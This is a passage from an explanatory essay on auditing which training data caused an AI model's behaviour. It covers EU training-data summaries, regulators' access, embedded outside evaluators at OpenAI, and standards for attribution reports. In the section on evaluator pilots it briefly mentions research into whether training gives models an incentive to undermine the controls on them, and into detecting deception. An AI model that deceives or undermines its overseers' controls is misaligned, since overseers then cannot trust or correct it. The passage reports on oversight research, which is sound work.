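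Published summaries often contain less than this. The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL), a research group in Dublin, collects and grades them. AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) found that most developers mentioned Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, without stating which version they had used. None listed the websites they crawled. In early December 2026, AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency* listed 80 summaries and another 46 models that seemed to lack a required one. Its grades for OpenAI's and Anthropic's summaries were C or C+ for transparency and D+ for usefulness. Some smaller developers, such as the French company Pleias, received the top grades. Many older models have no summary yet because developers have until August 2027 to publish one for models released before August 2025, according to the European Commission's *General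 FAQ*.

Regulators can demand information that the public doesn't see. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that since August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their developers. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information that month, according to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. But testing a finished model shows only what it does. To find out whether a group of documents was necessary for a behaviour, a regulator would also need the data, the training code and enough compute to retrain the model without them, or a developer willing to do it.

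Some developers have begun to let outside assessors work inside the company. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains that, until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model shortly before its release. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, announces pilots with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the pilot closest to attribution, in which six people will spend four months at OpenAI, partly to investigate whether training gives models an incentive to undermine the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a pilot in which staff will spend six weeks reviewing how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviours such as deception.

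Accounts differ on how much these assessors can see. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reports that Anthropic pledged to give outside evaluators the same access as employees, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then promised to do the same. NPR (2026), in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, describes the resulting pilot as apparently much more restrictive. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, reports that Apollo's head of research said in December that OpenAI had limited the assessment to "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation.

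Partial access to the training data is a particular problem when causes are redundant. An assessor who sees only the fine-tuning data may show that some of those data were sufficient for a behaviour. But if the behaviour persists when the model is trained without them, the assessor cannot search the pretraining data for another cause.

### Judging attribution by decisions or by agreement

Matlin and colleagues argue that developers should judge attribution by whether it helps them choose pretraining data. They distinguish what a document has contributed from what similar documents would add to the next training run, since a model may already have learned all it can from them. They think attribution should identify general properties of useful or harmful text. Developers would then select new data by these properties and compare the results with those of selection methods that need less compute,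 keeping total compute equal. Matlin and colleagues accept that their position fails if those methods perform equally well.

Under this standard, auditors do not have to decide whether each redundant example is a cause, because a developer only needs to know what a change to the data would do. Searching for general properties also helps, because a filter for a harmful property could remove the examples from A, B and C together, including any that nobody had scored.

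Redundancy is also a problem when the developer chooses which changes to test. If A and B are each enough to cause the behaviour, dropping only A or only B won't help, and the developer may decide to keep both. A filter that prevents the behaviour in the next training run also doesn't show which documents caused it in the last one. Matlin and colleagues treat that as a separate question with its own evidence, so their standard cannot replace an audit of an existing model.

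Wührl, Ruckdeschel and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* that no single kind of attribution can suit everyone. They want writers, readers, publishers, platforms and AI companies to negotiate the terms for each use and then test whether the result meets their goals. For example, a blanket licence may satisfy a writer who mainly wants payment, but one who wants to build a reputation needs credit for particular works.

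The parties can reasonably negotiate what retraining cannot settle, such as which unit to count and how to divide responsibility, but the outcome may depend on who has a vote. Suppose A, B and C vote on how to divide the blame. Counting suppliers instead of examples would raise B's share from 30 to 50 per cent and reduce the shares of A and C, so A and C would outvote B and choose suppliers. If the behaviour were valuable and the three were dividing a payment, A and C would vote to count examples instead, and B's share would fall from 50 to 30 per cent. Wührl and colleagues point out that large publishers and platforms have far more power than individual writers and readers. Whatever the parties agree, the behaviour would still persist if only A were removed.

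### What an audit report should state

The auditor should choose the unit of attribution and the measure of behaviour before calculating any scores, and should state in the report which unit they chose and why. If another unit would be equally reasonable, the report should give the shares for both.

An audit should also describe the comparison model. An auditor could compare the harmful model with the same model before fine-tuning, with one trained on less data, or with one trained on harmless text in place of the harmful text. These comparisons can give different results. For example, deleting a fifth of the data usually also shortens training, whereas replacing it keeps the length the same.

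The central evidence should come from retraining the model without the whole suspected group of examples, and from retraining it with that group but without the other candidates. Each result needs a control that uses a random group of the same size. Testing more than one size is worthwhile because, as Reddy and colleagues found, removing a larger group can have less effect than removing a smaller one. If retraining the full model would take too much compute, the report should state what the auditor used instead, such as a smaller model or a restart from a checkpoint, and what that substitute leaves untested.

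Every condition needs several random seeds, and the report should give the spread of results as well as the average. Paulo and colleagues set a good example by using 12 runs for each version of their data.

Finally, the report should list any other sets of data that explain the behaviour equally well, and describe how the auditor searched for them. For the three suppliers, it could state that A's data or B's data alone would have been enough to cause the behaviour, so removing only one of them would not have prevented it, but removing both would have. It could add that C made no difference in any combination of suppliers, although its one harmful example was as potent as any of the other nine. If the report said only that A was 60 per cent responsible, a reader might wrongly expect that dropping A would solve most of the problem.
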